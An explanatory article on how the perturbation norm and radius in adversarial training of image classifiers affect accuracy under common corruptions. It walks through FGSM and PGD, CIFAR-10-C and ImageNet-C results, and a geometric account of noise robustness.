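# Choosing the perturbation radius and norm in adversarial training for robustness to common image corruptions

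## Adversarial training, perturbation budgets and common corruptions

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model to inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a set limit, to make the model perform as badly as possible. Researchers developed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person hardly notices but that lead the model to a wrong answer. For image classifiers, the limit consists of a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, and a radius, the largest size allowed. Common corruptions are the noise, blur, fog and compression damage that images pick up from cameras, weather and file formats, with no attacker involved. Adversarial training can help with these too, but whether and how much it helps depends on the norm and the radius.

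### One image and one classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list x of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier turns that list into ten probabilities, one for each class. Its output depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers denoted θ in the formulas below.

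The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on image x when the correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Standard training repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Most attacks start by holding the weights fixed and taking the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. This gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss.

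Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. With 3,072 inputs, shifting each by 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record, moves the output by about 12m. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

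### Two ways to measure a change

Suppose a grey image has only three pixels. Change A raises every pixel by 0.03, while change B raises one pixel by 0.05 and leaves the other two alone.

Consider a perturbation A that changes three pixels by 0.03 each, and a perturbation B that changes one pixel by 0.05. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which is 0.03 for A and 0.05 for B. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √(3 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.052 for A and 0.05 for B. An L∞ limit of 0.03 therefore allows only A, and an L2 limit of 0.05 allows only B. Under an L∞ limit, every pixel can change by the full amount at once. An L2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can make small changes across the whole image or larger changes to a few pixels. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm, and converting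 a radius from one norm to the other depends on the number of pixels.

### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each image x, the inner maximisation selects the change δ, of norm at most ε, that raises the loss most. E averages this worst-case loss over images and their labels, and the outer minimisation selects weights that make the average small. In practice x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 to remain a valid image. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to standard training. The radius sets how hard the training task is. For fixed weights, a larger ε cannot lower the inner maximum, because every change allowed at the smaller radius is still allowed.

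Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size, so training relies on approximate attacks. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors derived by treating the loss as a straight line around the image:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Suppose the three pixels are (0.50, 0.20, 0.98), the gradient of the loss there is (2, −1, 2), and ε is 0.03 in L∞. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, giving δ = (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), so the middle pixel changes as much as the others although its slope is half as steep. Adding δ gives (0.53, 0.17, 1.01), which is clipped to (0.53, 0.17, 1.00) because pixel values can't exceed 1. The L2 version of the attack divides the gradient by its length, here 3, and multiplies by ε. With ε again 0.03, this gives δ = (0.02, −0.01, 0.02), so pixels with steeper slopes change more.

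Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Its L∞ update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here the gradient is computed at the current image xᵗ, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For the same three pixels with α = 0.02, the first step leads to (0.52, 0.18, 1.00), which is within the limit. If the gradient at this new point is (1, 1, 2), the middle slope has changed sign. The second step then leads to (0.54, 0.20, 1.02), which the projection moves back to (0.53, 0.20, 1.00). FGSM would have left the middle pixel at 0.17 because it computes the gradient only once. When the loss is nearly linear within the radius, the two attacks give nearly the same result, and Mądry's group noted that this tends to hold for small ε.

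The training loop then computes the loss on the altered image and updates the weights as usual. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case point gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not quite hold for these networks, because the loss has kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry's experiments.

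Each attack step adds roughly one forward and backward pass through the network. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, reported 0.8 hours for standard training on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 hours for one-step adversarial training. Ten-step PGD takes several times longer. People use it at larger radii because one-step training there is prone to catastrophic overfitting, where the model resists FGSM but not PGD.

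### The customary radii

Mądry's group trained on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, with seven PGD steps of 2/255 from a random starting point, and that radius became the convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of defended models with fixed limits: 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Such limits are chosen with attackers in mind. A change that small should not alter the picture's true label, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake.

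*PRBench* (2025), a more recent benchmark, still uses a radius of 8/255 for training on CIFAR-10, with ten steps of 2/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 models on the leaderboard's 8/255 track and 20 on its L2 track with the same or closely related architectures after standard training. On unaltered images, the 8/255 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate and the L2 models 3.5 points less accurate. Bunzel attributes the difference to 0.5 in L2 being the weaker threat, despite the larger number. None of these radii was chosen to improve robustness to corruptions such as fog or blur.

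### The corruption test sets

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests for robustness to common image corruptions. The tests simulate 15 kinds of corruption in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
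| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, frosted windows, a camera moving quickly or rushing towards its subject |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, stretched image regions, enlarged low-resolution pictures, lossy compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, from barely visible to extreme, which makes 75 test conditions. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption between images, so that each foggy image, for example, has different fog. They applied the corruptions to the ImageNet validation images to create ImageNet-C. *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at each severity of each corruption, or 750,000 corrupted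 images in total. Kireev et al. also used ImageNet-100-C, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class, making it practical to train many models at different radii.

The benchmark's rules prohibit training on the test corruptions, because networks easily learn one distortion without becoming robust to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cited earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not generalize to other blurs. They supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that researchers could tune their settings without using the test set.

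Keeping training augmentations separate from the test corruptions takes some care. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, using operations such as rotation but excluding contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness because these overlapped with the test corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) then tested existing methods on a second set of corruptions, including checkerboards, ripples and sparkles. AugMix's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 11.1% on the original corruptions to 16.0% on the new ones. A harder test set is a poor general explanation for such gaps, because the baseline's error on ImageNet was nearly the same on both sets. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to part of each training image, beat that baseline by 8.8 points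 on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions.

Gaussian augmentation, which is training on images with added random Gaussian noise, breaks the rule because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions. Kireev's team therefore reported its Gaussian augmentation results only as an illustration. The team noted that dropping Gaussian noise from the test would not make the comparison fair, because the training also affects performance on the other noise corruptions. Adversarial training is less open to this objection because its perturbations are computed from the classifier's own gradient, not taken from a list of corruptions.

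The rule against training on the test corruptions has become hard to keep for models trained on images scraped from the web. Those images include some with blur and JPEG artifacts, and according to *LAION-C* (2025), most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to these models. This is much less of a problem for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet alone.

### Three kinds of accuracy

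Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly.

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images a network still labels correctly under an attack of a stated norm and radius. Ideally, an image would count as correct only if no allowed change could make the network mislabel it, but checking every change is computationally infeasible. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. Mądry's 8/255 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after standard training. Under attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. RobustBench addresses this dependence on the attack by running AutoAttack, a fixed series of four strong attacks, on every model.

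Corruption accuracy is accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions and five severities. In Kireev's experiments, a standard network had 95.1% clean accuracy and 74.6% corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 86.6% and 47.5% on ImageNet-100. The average weights every corruption equally, so a method that gained ten points on each of the three noises and nothing elsewhere would gain two points overall. Mean corruption error (mCE), the usual summary on ImageNet-C, divides a classifier's total error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a deep network from 2012, and averages the 15 ratios, so lower is better.

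### Small chosen changes and large random ones

Adversarial accuracy measures performance on the worst case within a small set of changes, chosen to fool the classifier, while corruption accuracy measures average performance on changes that are often large and do not depend on the classifier. Robustness to one need not bring robustness to the other, and there is early evidence that training on random noise does not bring adversarial robustness. Goodfellow et al. trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack. These networks misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for an adversarially trained network. Random noise is about as likely to push an image against any given direction as along it, so on average it hardly moves the image in the directions an attacker would use.

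The adversarial training objective constrains the classifier only within the perturbation radius, and most common corruptions move an image far outside it. Within the radius, if the loss stays low for the worst change, it also stays low for every other change, including random ones. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on clean images, which is a disadvantage for a model that has to recognise corrupted ones.

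An early result suggested that adversarial training might still improve robustness to common corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a public model trained with adversarial logit pairing, an L∞ defence that other researchers had already broken. On sequences of slightly changing images, the model's predictions flipped 41% less often than before that training. They measured only this one model's stability under mild changes, not its accuracy under heavy fog or blur. The remaining questions are whether training on small, adversarially chosen changes can raise accuracy on large, random ones, and if so, at what radius and in which norm.

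## How corruption accuracy depends on the radius

Four studies from 2019 and 2020 tested adversarially trained classifiers on common corruptions or similar changes, with conflicting conclusions about whether the training helped. All four used networks from earlier work on adversarial attacks, and none varied the radius. A later group trained one network design on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii. Corruption accuracy rose by more than eight points at small radii, but at the larger radius customary in attack research it had fallen back to roughly its starting level.

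### Tests of existing models

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the public CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had trained at 8/255 in L∞. Its corruption accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for a standard network. They used the benchmark's 15 official corruptions, but replaced Gaussian noise and frost with speckle noise and Gaussian blur, two of its extra corruptions. Leaving out Gaussian noise made sense because they also tested networks trained on it.

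Early results from those noise-trained networks suggested that corruption accuracy depends on the strength of the noise. Ford and colleagues drew a noise level for each training image at random between zero and an upper limit. Corruption accuracy was 81.2% with a limit of 0.1, but fell to 74.7%, worse than standard training, with a limit of 0.4. They had only one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, so they couldn't make the same comparison for the radius. They also couldn't test adversarial training on ImageNet, because they knew of no public ImageNet model that resisted attacks well.

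A year later such models existed, and *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reported the opposite result for two ImageNet networks that other groups had adversarially trained in L∞. A ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for the standard version. A ResNet-152 with added denoising layers scored 35.0%, compared with 45.0%. Fog and contrast accounted for about half of each loss. A third network, an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations (single changes that fool a network on many different images), gained about one point overall but lost slightly when the noise corruptions were excluded. The paper does not state the radius for any of the three.

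Rusak and colleagues chose the strength of random noise much more carefully. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 at several noise levels, found that a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, and called the noise level a crucial hyperparameter. The network then reached 49.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, although that test includes Gaussian noise. So they compared tuned noise training with untuned adversarial training.

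Adversarially trained networks also did worse on corrupted handwritten digits. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applied 15 corruptions to the test images of MNIST, a dataset of small black-and-white digits. Some of the corruptions, such as rotation or a zigzag line drawn across the digit, do not come from ImageNet-C. An ordinary convolutional network scored 91.2% on average. Three adversarially trained networks scored between 78.9% and 81.1%, so they made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors. Mu and Gilmer don't give the training radii. For comparison, *PRBench* trains on MNIST at 0.3, nearly ten times its radius of 8/255 for photographs.

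The standard network in that comparison had a different architecture from the other three, which makes the ratio hard to interpret. Rusak and colleagues made a fairer comparison by pairing each robust MNIST network with a standard one of the same architecture. The robust networks still made 1.2 to 1.9 times as many errors, but the gap was smaller than in the first comparison.

A good reason not to carry the MNIST result over to photographs is that almost every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1. A network can therefore resist perturbations by rounding each pixel at a threshold near 0.5, which removes any change of 0.3 to a black or white pixel. Earlier researchers had found that the L∞ network from Mądry's group does something like this, and Mu and Gilmer, like Ford and colleagues, consider it the likely explanation for the MNIST result. Rounding doesn't help with a rotated digit, and it can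 do harm when fog or extra brightness lifts a dark background past the threshold. Photographs have pixels at every level of brightness, so rounding would destroy most of the picture.

In the fourth study, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing on a ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They give no radius in their discussion of the result. Rusak and colleagues later cited the result as better robustness on Tiny ImageNet-C, the corruption test, but the gain was in the stability of predictions, which can be very stable and still wrong.

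According to Kireev and colleagues, the common view after these studies was that adversarial training lowers corruption accuracy or at least does not improve it. They objected that earlier work had used public robust models without adjusting the radius.

### One network at many radii

Kireev and colleagues made the missing comparison in a paper at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. At each radius on a grid, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network of the same family, from random weights for 150 passes through CIFAR-10. The L∞ grid ran from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and the L2 grid from 0.01 to 1. They trained every network entirely on attacked images, with random flips and crops as the only other augmentation. They scored each network at the end of training rather than at its best point during training. If the best radius fell at the edge of a grid, they extended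 the grid.

Corruption accuracy was 74.5% with standard training. Adversarial training in L∞ raised it to 82.7% at a radius of 1/255, which lets each colour value change by one step on the 8-bit scale, too little for anyone to notice. At the customary radius of 8/255, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below standard training.

The L∞ comparison has one flaw. Kireev and colleagues used the one-step FGSM attack at small radii but switched to ten-step PGD at 8/255, to avoid catastrophic overfitting. In principle the change of attack could have contributed to the fall. The L2 sweep makes this unlikely, because it used a one-step attack throughout and has the same shape:

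| L2 radius | Corruption accuracy | Change from standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 74.6% | – |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | +3.6 |
| 0.05 | 81.9% | +7.3 |
| 0.08 | 83.1% | +8.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | +8.8 |
| 0.15 | 83.3% | +8.7 |
| 0.2 | 82.9% | +8.3 |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | +4.8 |
| 1 | 73.7% | −0.9 |

Corruption accuracy rises quickly at small radii. Training with an L2 radius of 0.01 raises it by 3.6 points, about 40% of the largest gain in the table. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about a twentieth of an 8-bit step.

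The curve is nearly flat between 0.08 and 0.2, with all four averages within half a point of each other. Kireev and colleagues trained a related method three times with different random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the L2 networks vary by about as much from run to run, the differences between 0.08, 0.1 and 0.15 are too small to show which is best. It is safer to say that the best radius lies somewhere in this range than that it is 0.1.

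Outside the plateau, the accuracy loss depends on whether the radius is too small or too large. Halving the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, while doubling it lowers accuracy by only 0.5. With a tenfold change, the larger radius does worse, losing 9.7 points at 1 compared with 5.2 at 0.01. No radius below the plateau did worse than standard training. The RobustBench radius of 0.5 beats standard training by 4.8 points but is 4.0 points below the best setting. By linear interpolation between the last two rows of the table, accuracy drops to that of standard training at a radius of about 0.9.

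The two sweeps are also reasonably consistent. If an L∞ attack moves every value by 1/255, the change has an L2 norm of about 0.22, just past the plateau. At 8/255 the norm is about 1.74, well beyond the radius where L2 training started to lower corruption accuracy.

Choosing the best radius on the test corruptions could overstate the benefit of adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues checked for this on CIFAR-10 by repeating the selection with the four extra corruptions that the benchmark supplies for tuning, and they got the same radii as before for both norms. They also repeated the search with a much larger network, a WRN-28-10 (28 layers, each ten times the usual width). Its corruption accuracy rose from 75.6% with standard training to 84.8% at the best L∞ radius and 85.5% at the best L2 radius, so the gain isn't limited to small networks. The best radius does depend on the mix of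 corruptions in the benchmark, since a radius of 0.05 works best for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise.

Calibration also changed with the radius. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of the mismatch, was 16.6% on corrupted images for the standard network, 10.8% at 1/255 in L∞ and 10.5% at 0.1 in L2. Unlike accuracy, calibration tended to keep improving as the radius grew. Kireev and colleagues expected this, because a classifier that gave every class the same probability would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration error alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing the radius.

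### Why the gain reverses

Kireev and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. A larger radius makes the network's predictions more stable when the image changes, but it also makes the network worse at recognising unaltered images, and eventually the second effect outweighs the first. The trade-off is easier to see with corruption accuracy C written as clean accuracy A minus the drop D that corruption causes:

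C(ε) = A(ε) − D(ε)

This is true by definition, since D is the difference between the other two quantities. Corruption accuracy therefore rises with the radius as long as D falls faster than A, and it peaks where the two fall at the same rate. The explanation works if most of the fall in D comes at small radii and most of the fall in A comes at larger ones.

The available CIFAR-10 numbers fit that pattern. The last two rows of this table combine corruption accuracies from Ford and colleagues with clean accuracies that Mądry's group reported for the same kind of network.

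| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 20.5 |
| ResNet-18, L∞ 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.6 |
| ResNet-18, L2 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.2 |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 95.2% | 76.3% | 18.9 |
| Wide ResNet, L∞ 8/255 | 87.3% | 80.9% | 6.4 |

Training at the small radii halves the ResNet-18's accuracy drop under corruption and lowers its clean accuracy by less than two points. Larger radii can add much less, because even a network unaffected by corruption could recover only the remaining ten points or so. The wide network at 8/255 had already lost eight points of clean accuracy.

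The paper doesn't report clean accuracy for the ResNet-18 at large radii. Accuracy on brightened images is a fair substitute, because the standard network classifies them almost as accurately as clean ones. It was 93.3% with standard training, 92.0% at an L2 radius of 0.1, 85.4% at 0.5 and 79.0% at 1. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore occurs at radii beyond the plateau, as it should if the explanation is right.

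The losses on ImageNet look similar. In an attack test by Rusak and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 75.2% for the standard one. An L∞ attack of size 0.001, about a quarter of an 8-bit step, reduced the standard network to 18.1% but the adversarially trained one only to 58.5%, so the training had worked as a defence. Its accuracy also fell somewhat less on ImageNet-C, by about 31 points compared with 36, but this 5-point difference didn't make up for a clean accuracy almost 15 points lower.

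If this explanation is right, adversarial training should help more as corruptions become more severe, because stability then matters more and clean accuracy matters less. The accuracies Kireev and colleagues report for each severity support this prediction. On CIFAR-10-C, the L2 network's advantage over standard training grew from 3.5 points at the mildest severity to 13.9 at the worst. On ImageNet-100-C, the best L2 network was 0.8 points less accurate than the standard one at the mildest severity and 2.5 points more accurate at the worst.

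An extreme case is a network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. On the 100 ImageNet classes, its clean accuracy was only 71.5%, compared with 86.6% for a standard network. Its accuracy was nine points lower than the standard network's at the mildest corruption severity, but nearly four points higher at the worst. The comparison is loose because it was a larger network with different training settings. Still, the pattern suggests that someone who expects only heavy corruption should use a larger radius than the one with the best average accuracy. A sweep of radii broken down by severity would test this, but the paper gives severity figures only for the best radius in each norm.

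Clean accuracy doesn't fully determine corruption accuracy, and it is hard to raise without also increasing the drop between the two. AdvProp is a variant of adversarial training that mixes clean and attacked images and keeps separate normalisation layers for each. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, it reached a clean accuracy of 94.7%, 1.4 points above ordinary L∞ training, but its corruption accuracy was only 0.2 points higher because the drop grew by 1.2 points.

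Some losses also start too early for a fall in clean accuracy to cause them. Accuracy on fog and contrast is already lower at an L2 radius of 0.01, where the average over all corruptions is rising steeply. A fall in clean accuracy doesn't explain the MNIST results either. The three robust networks that Mu and Gilmer tested were within one point of the ordinary network on clean digits but lost ten points or more on corrupted ones. The clean-accuracy explanation works well for large radii on photographs, but it doesn't cover a network that has learned a defence suited to one particular norm.

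### The smaller gain on ImageNet-100

Kireev and colleagues repeated the search on ImageNet-100 and found almost no gain. Corruption accuracy was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% at the best L∞ radius and 48.4% at the best L2 radius. The best L2 radius removed less than 2% of the errors on corrupted images, compared with about a third on CIFAR-10.

They presented this as the first evidence that adversarial training helps on ImageNet-C as well as on CIFAR-10-C, but the evidence is thin. The L∞ gain of 0.2 points is no larger than the variation between random seeds that they measured on CIFAR-10, and they report no repeated runs on ImageNet-100. The L2 gain of 0.9 points is more believable, although the accuracies they list for the five severities average 48.2%, which would make the gain 0.7 points. Calibration error fell slightly with L2 training, from 10.0% to 9.4%, but rose to 12.4% with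 L∞ training.

The augmentation method AugMix reached 52.3% with the same network, so a ceiling on the benchmark can't explain the small gain.

The search may have missed a better setting, but probably not a much better one. The L2 grid had four radii (0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), and the best must have been 0.05 or 0.1 because the best value was never at the edge of a grid. These look like the radii that worked on CIFAR-10, but an ImageNet-100 image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same L2 radius spread evenly allows only a seventh of the change per value. The L∞ grid doesn't have this problem, as it went up to 4/255, and it gave even less improvement.

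On ImageNet-100, the best L2 network lost only 0.3 points of clean accuracy, but the drop from clean to corruption accuracy shrank by only 1.2 points, from 39.1 to 37.9. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 1.5 and 10.3 points. Larger radii on ImageNet-100 evidently lowered clean accuracy by more than they reduced the drop, as they did for the public ImageNet models that Rusak and colleagues tested. Kireev and colleagues do not explain why the drop is so much harder to reduce on ImageNet-100. The two datasets differ in image size, number of classes and difficulty, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

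### Why 8/255 helped one network and not another

The sweep explains how a small radius can help and a large one hurt, but not the result that started the disagreement. At the same L∞ radius of 8/255 on the same dataset, Ford and colleagues measured a gain of 4.6 points and Kireev and colleagues a loss of 0.7. In a footnote, Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference in the exact numbers to a different architecture and different hyperparameters, but the results also differ in sign.

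The papers' different lists of corruptions don't explain the disagreement. Averaged over the 13 corruptions that both papers tested, accuracy in Ford and colleagues' results still rises from 77.4% to 80.8%, a gain of 3.4 points. Kireev and colleagues don't give separate results for each corruption at 8/255, but they do for the L2 network at a radius of 1, whose overall average is almost the same as that of the 8/255 network. Its loss is 0.9 points over the official 15 corruptions and almost 3 points over the shared 13. Adversarial training helps a great deal with Gaussian noise, so leaving that corruption out makes a large radius look worse and can't have created the gain.

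Architecture is a more plausible explanation. The network from Mądry's group was a wide ResNet with far more capacity than a ResNet-18, and a larger network may be able to fit the harder task at 8/255 while losing less clean accuracy. Kireev and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 at a range of radii, but they report only the best result in each norm. At those best radii, the larger network gained about one point more over standard training than the ResNet-18 did. The difference might be greater at 8/255, but the published figures don't show whether it is.

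The training procedures also differed. Mądry's group used seven attack steps, Kireev and colleagues used ten, and the learning schedules were not the same. On images with reduced contrast, the standard network of Ford and colleagues was 92.2% accurate and that of Kireev and colleagues only 76.4%, though neither was trained on attacked images. Some difference in architecture, preprocessing or training must have caused that gap, and it could easily have affected the adversarially trained networks too.

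The reversal therefore remains partly unexplained. Training a WRN-28-10 at 8/255 with the later group's settings and scoring it on the official list would show how much of the reversal comes from the architecture. The practical conclusion holds either way, because the best L∞ radius in the sweep was far smaller than 8/255. The WRN-28-10 reached 84.8% at its best L∞ radius, about four points above the 80.9% that Ford and colleagues measured at 8/255, though on a slightly different list of corruptions.

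### The radius in recent work

Research on attacks still uses the old radius of 8/255. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, uses it for most of its datasets to match previous work. This is reasonable for comparing defences against the same attacker, but it becomes a problem when researchers test the resulting networks on corruptions.

*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares several adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10-C, using the networks from its attack experiments without further tuning. Its proposed method had the highest average accuracy, 0.57 points ahead of plain adversarial training in second place. The test doesn't compare radii, so it neither confirms nor corrects the earlier sweep. But in that sweep, reducing the radius from 8/255 to 1/255 raised accuracy by 8.9 points with the same method,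 so the 0.57-point lead could easily change if each method were trained at its own best radius.

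## Why a small radius protects against much larger corruptions

The L2 radius that gave the best corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.1. Every corruption in the test set moves images much further than that, as Kireev and colleagues found when they measured the average L2 distance between clean and corrupted images:

| Corruption | Distance at mildest severity | Distance at worst severity |
|---|---|---|
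| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 |
| Elastic transformation | 7.37 | 4.76 |

The mildest Gaussian noise is 22 times as large as the training radius, and the worst fog is about 100 times as large. Even the mildest defocus blur, the smallest change measured, is four times as large. Resistance to attacks does not extend much beyond the training radius, yet training at a radius of 0.1 raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 83.4%. Ford and colleagues worked out a detailed and fairly good geometric explanation for noise.

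### A flat boundary and random noise

A linear classifier with two classes divides the space of images with a plane and gives each side one label. Suppose it labels a clean image correctly and the plane lies at distance d from that image. If noise never changes the true label, every noisy version beyond the plane is an error, so the errors fill a half-space.

Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters, because the rest moves the image parallel to it. Gaussian noise is equally strong in all directions, so this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image crosses the plane when that number exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the error rate μ is

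μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

In the example Ford and colleagues give, the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise vector is σ√n for n pixel values, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The classifier therefore withstands 99% of random changes of about that length, even though its nearest error is about 24 times closer. With only three pixel values, the typical noise would be 0.17 long, shorter than the distance to the nearest error. The gap comes from the number of dimensions, because in a large image nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the plane where errors begin.

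By the same formula, when σ = 0.1, a flat boundary at distance 0.1 leaves 16% of noisy copies on the wrong side. The share falls to 2.3% at distance 0.2 and 0.13% at 0.3. Moving the boundary from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore removes most of the errors, even though a change of 0.1 is too small to see and the noise vector is more than fifty times as long.

The formula gives roughly the right drop in accuracy for the benchmark's own noise. The distances in the table correspond to σ between about 0.04 and 0.10. For an image exactly 0.1 from the boundary, the predicted error rate rises from 0.6% at the mildest severity to 15% at the worst, and averages 8.5% over all five. The network that Kireev and colleagues trained at 0.1 was 10.2 points less accurate on Gaussian noise than on clean images, while the standard network was 48 points less accurate. The close match between 8.5% and 10.2 points is partly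 luck, because adversarial training doesn't place every image exactly 0.1 from the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved a related result. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is, with high probability, of the order of √n times the shortest distance. They extended this to boundaries with small curvature, which they measured by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. For fully random noise, their condition is very strict. If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 from the boundary, the ball needs a radius of more than 1,500, while the cube of valid images measures only 55 from corner to corner. The theorem therefore covers only boundaries that are almost flat, and measurements are needed to show whether trained networks behave the same way. Fawzi and colleagues found that the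 estimates were accurate in their experiments on deep networks.

We can check this roughly on ImageNet using figures from Rusak and colleagues. Gaussian noise had to reach a median length of 39 before a standard ResNet-50 misclassified an image. A worst-case change of length 0.12 was enough to make it misclassify nearly half of the images it had classified correctly. The first length is around 300 times the second. This ratio is of the same order as the square root of the number of values in an ImageNet picture (150,528), which is 388.

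### How closely trained networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noise and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For a linear classifier, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level, and for most images the distance PGD found was close to this. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat smaller.

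The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line. Its nearest errors were further away than its robustness to noise would predict, so some of the added distance did not improve that robustness. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training each increased both the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest errors, but augmentation had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. Rusak and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on noise improved adversarial robustness on ImageNet, raising accuracy under the L2 attack of size 0.12 from 41.1% to 49.0%.

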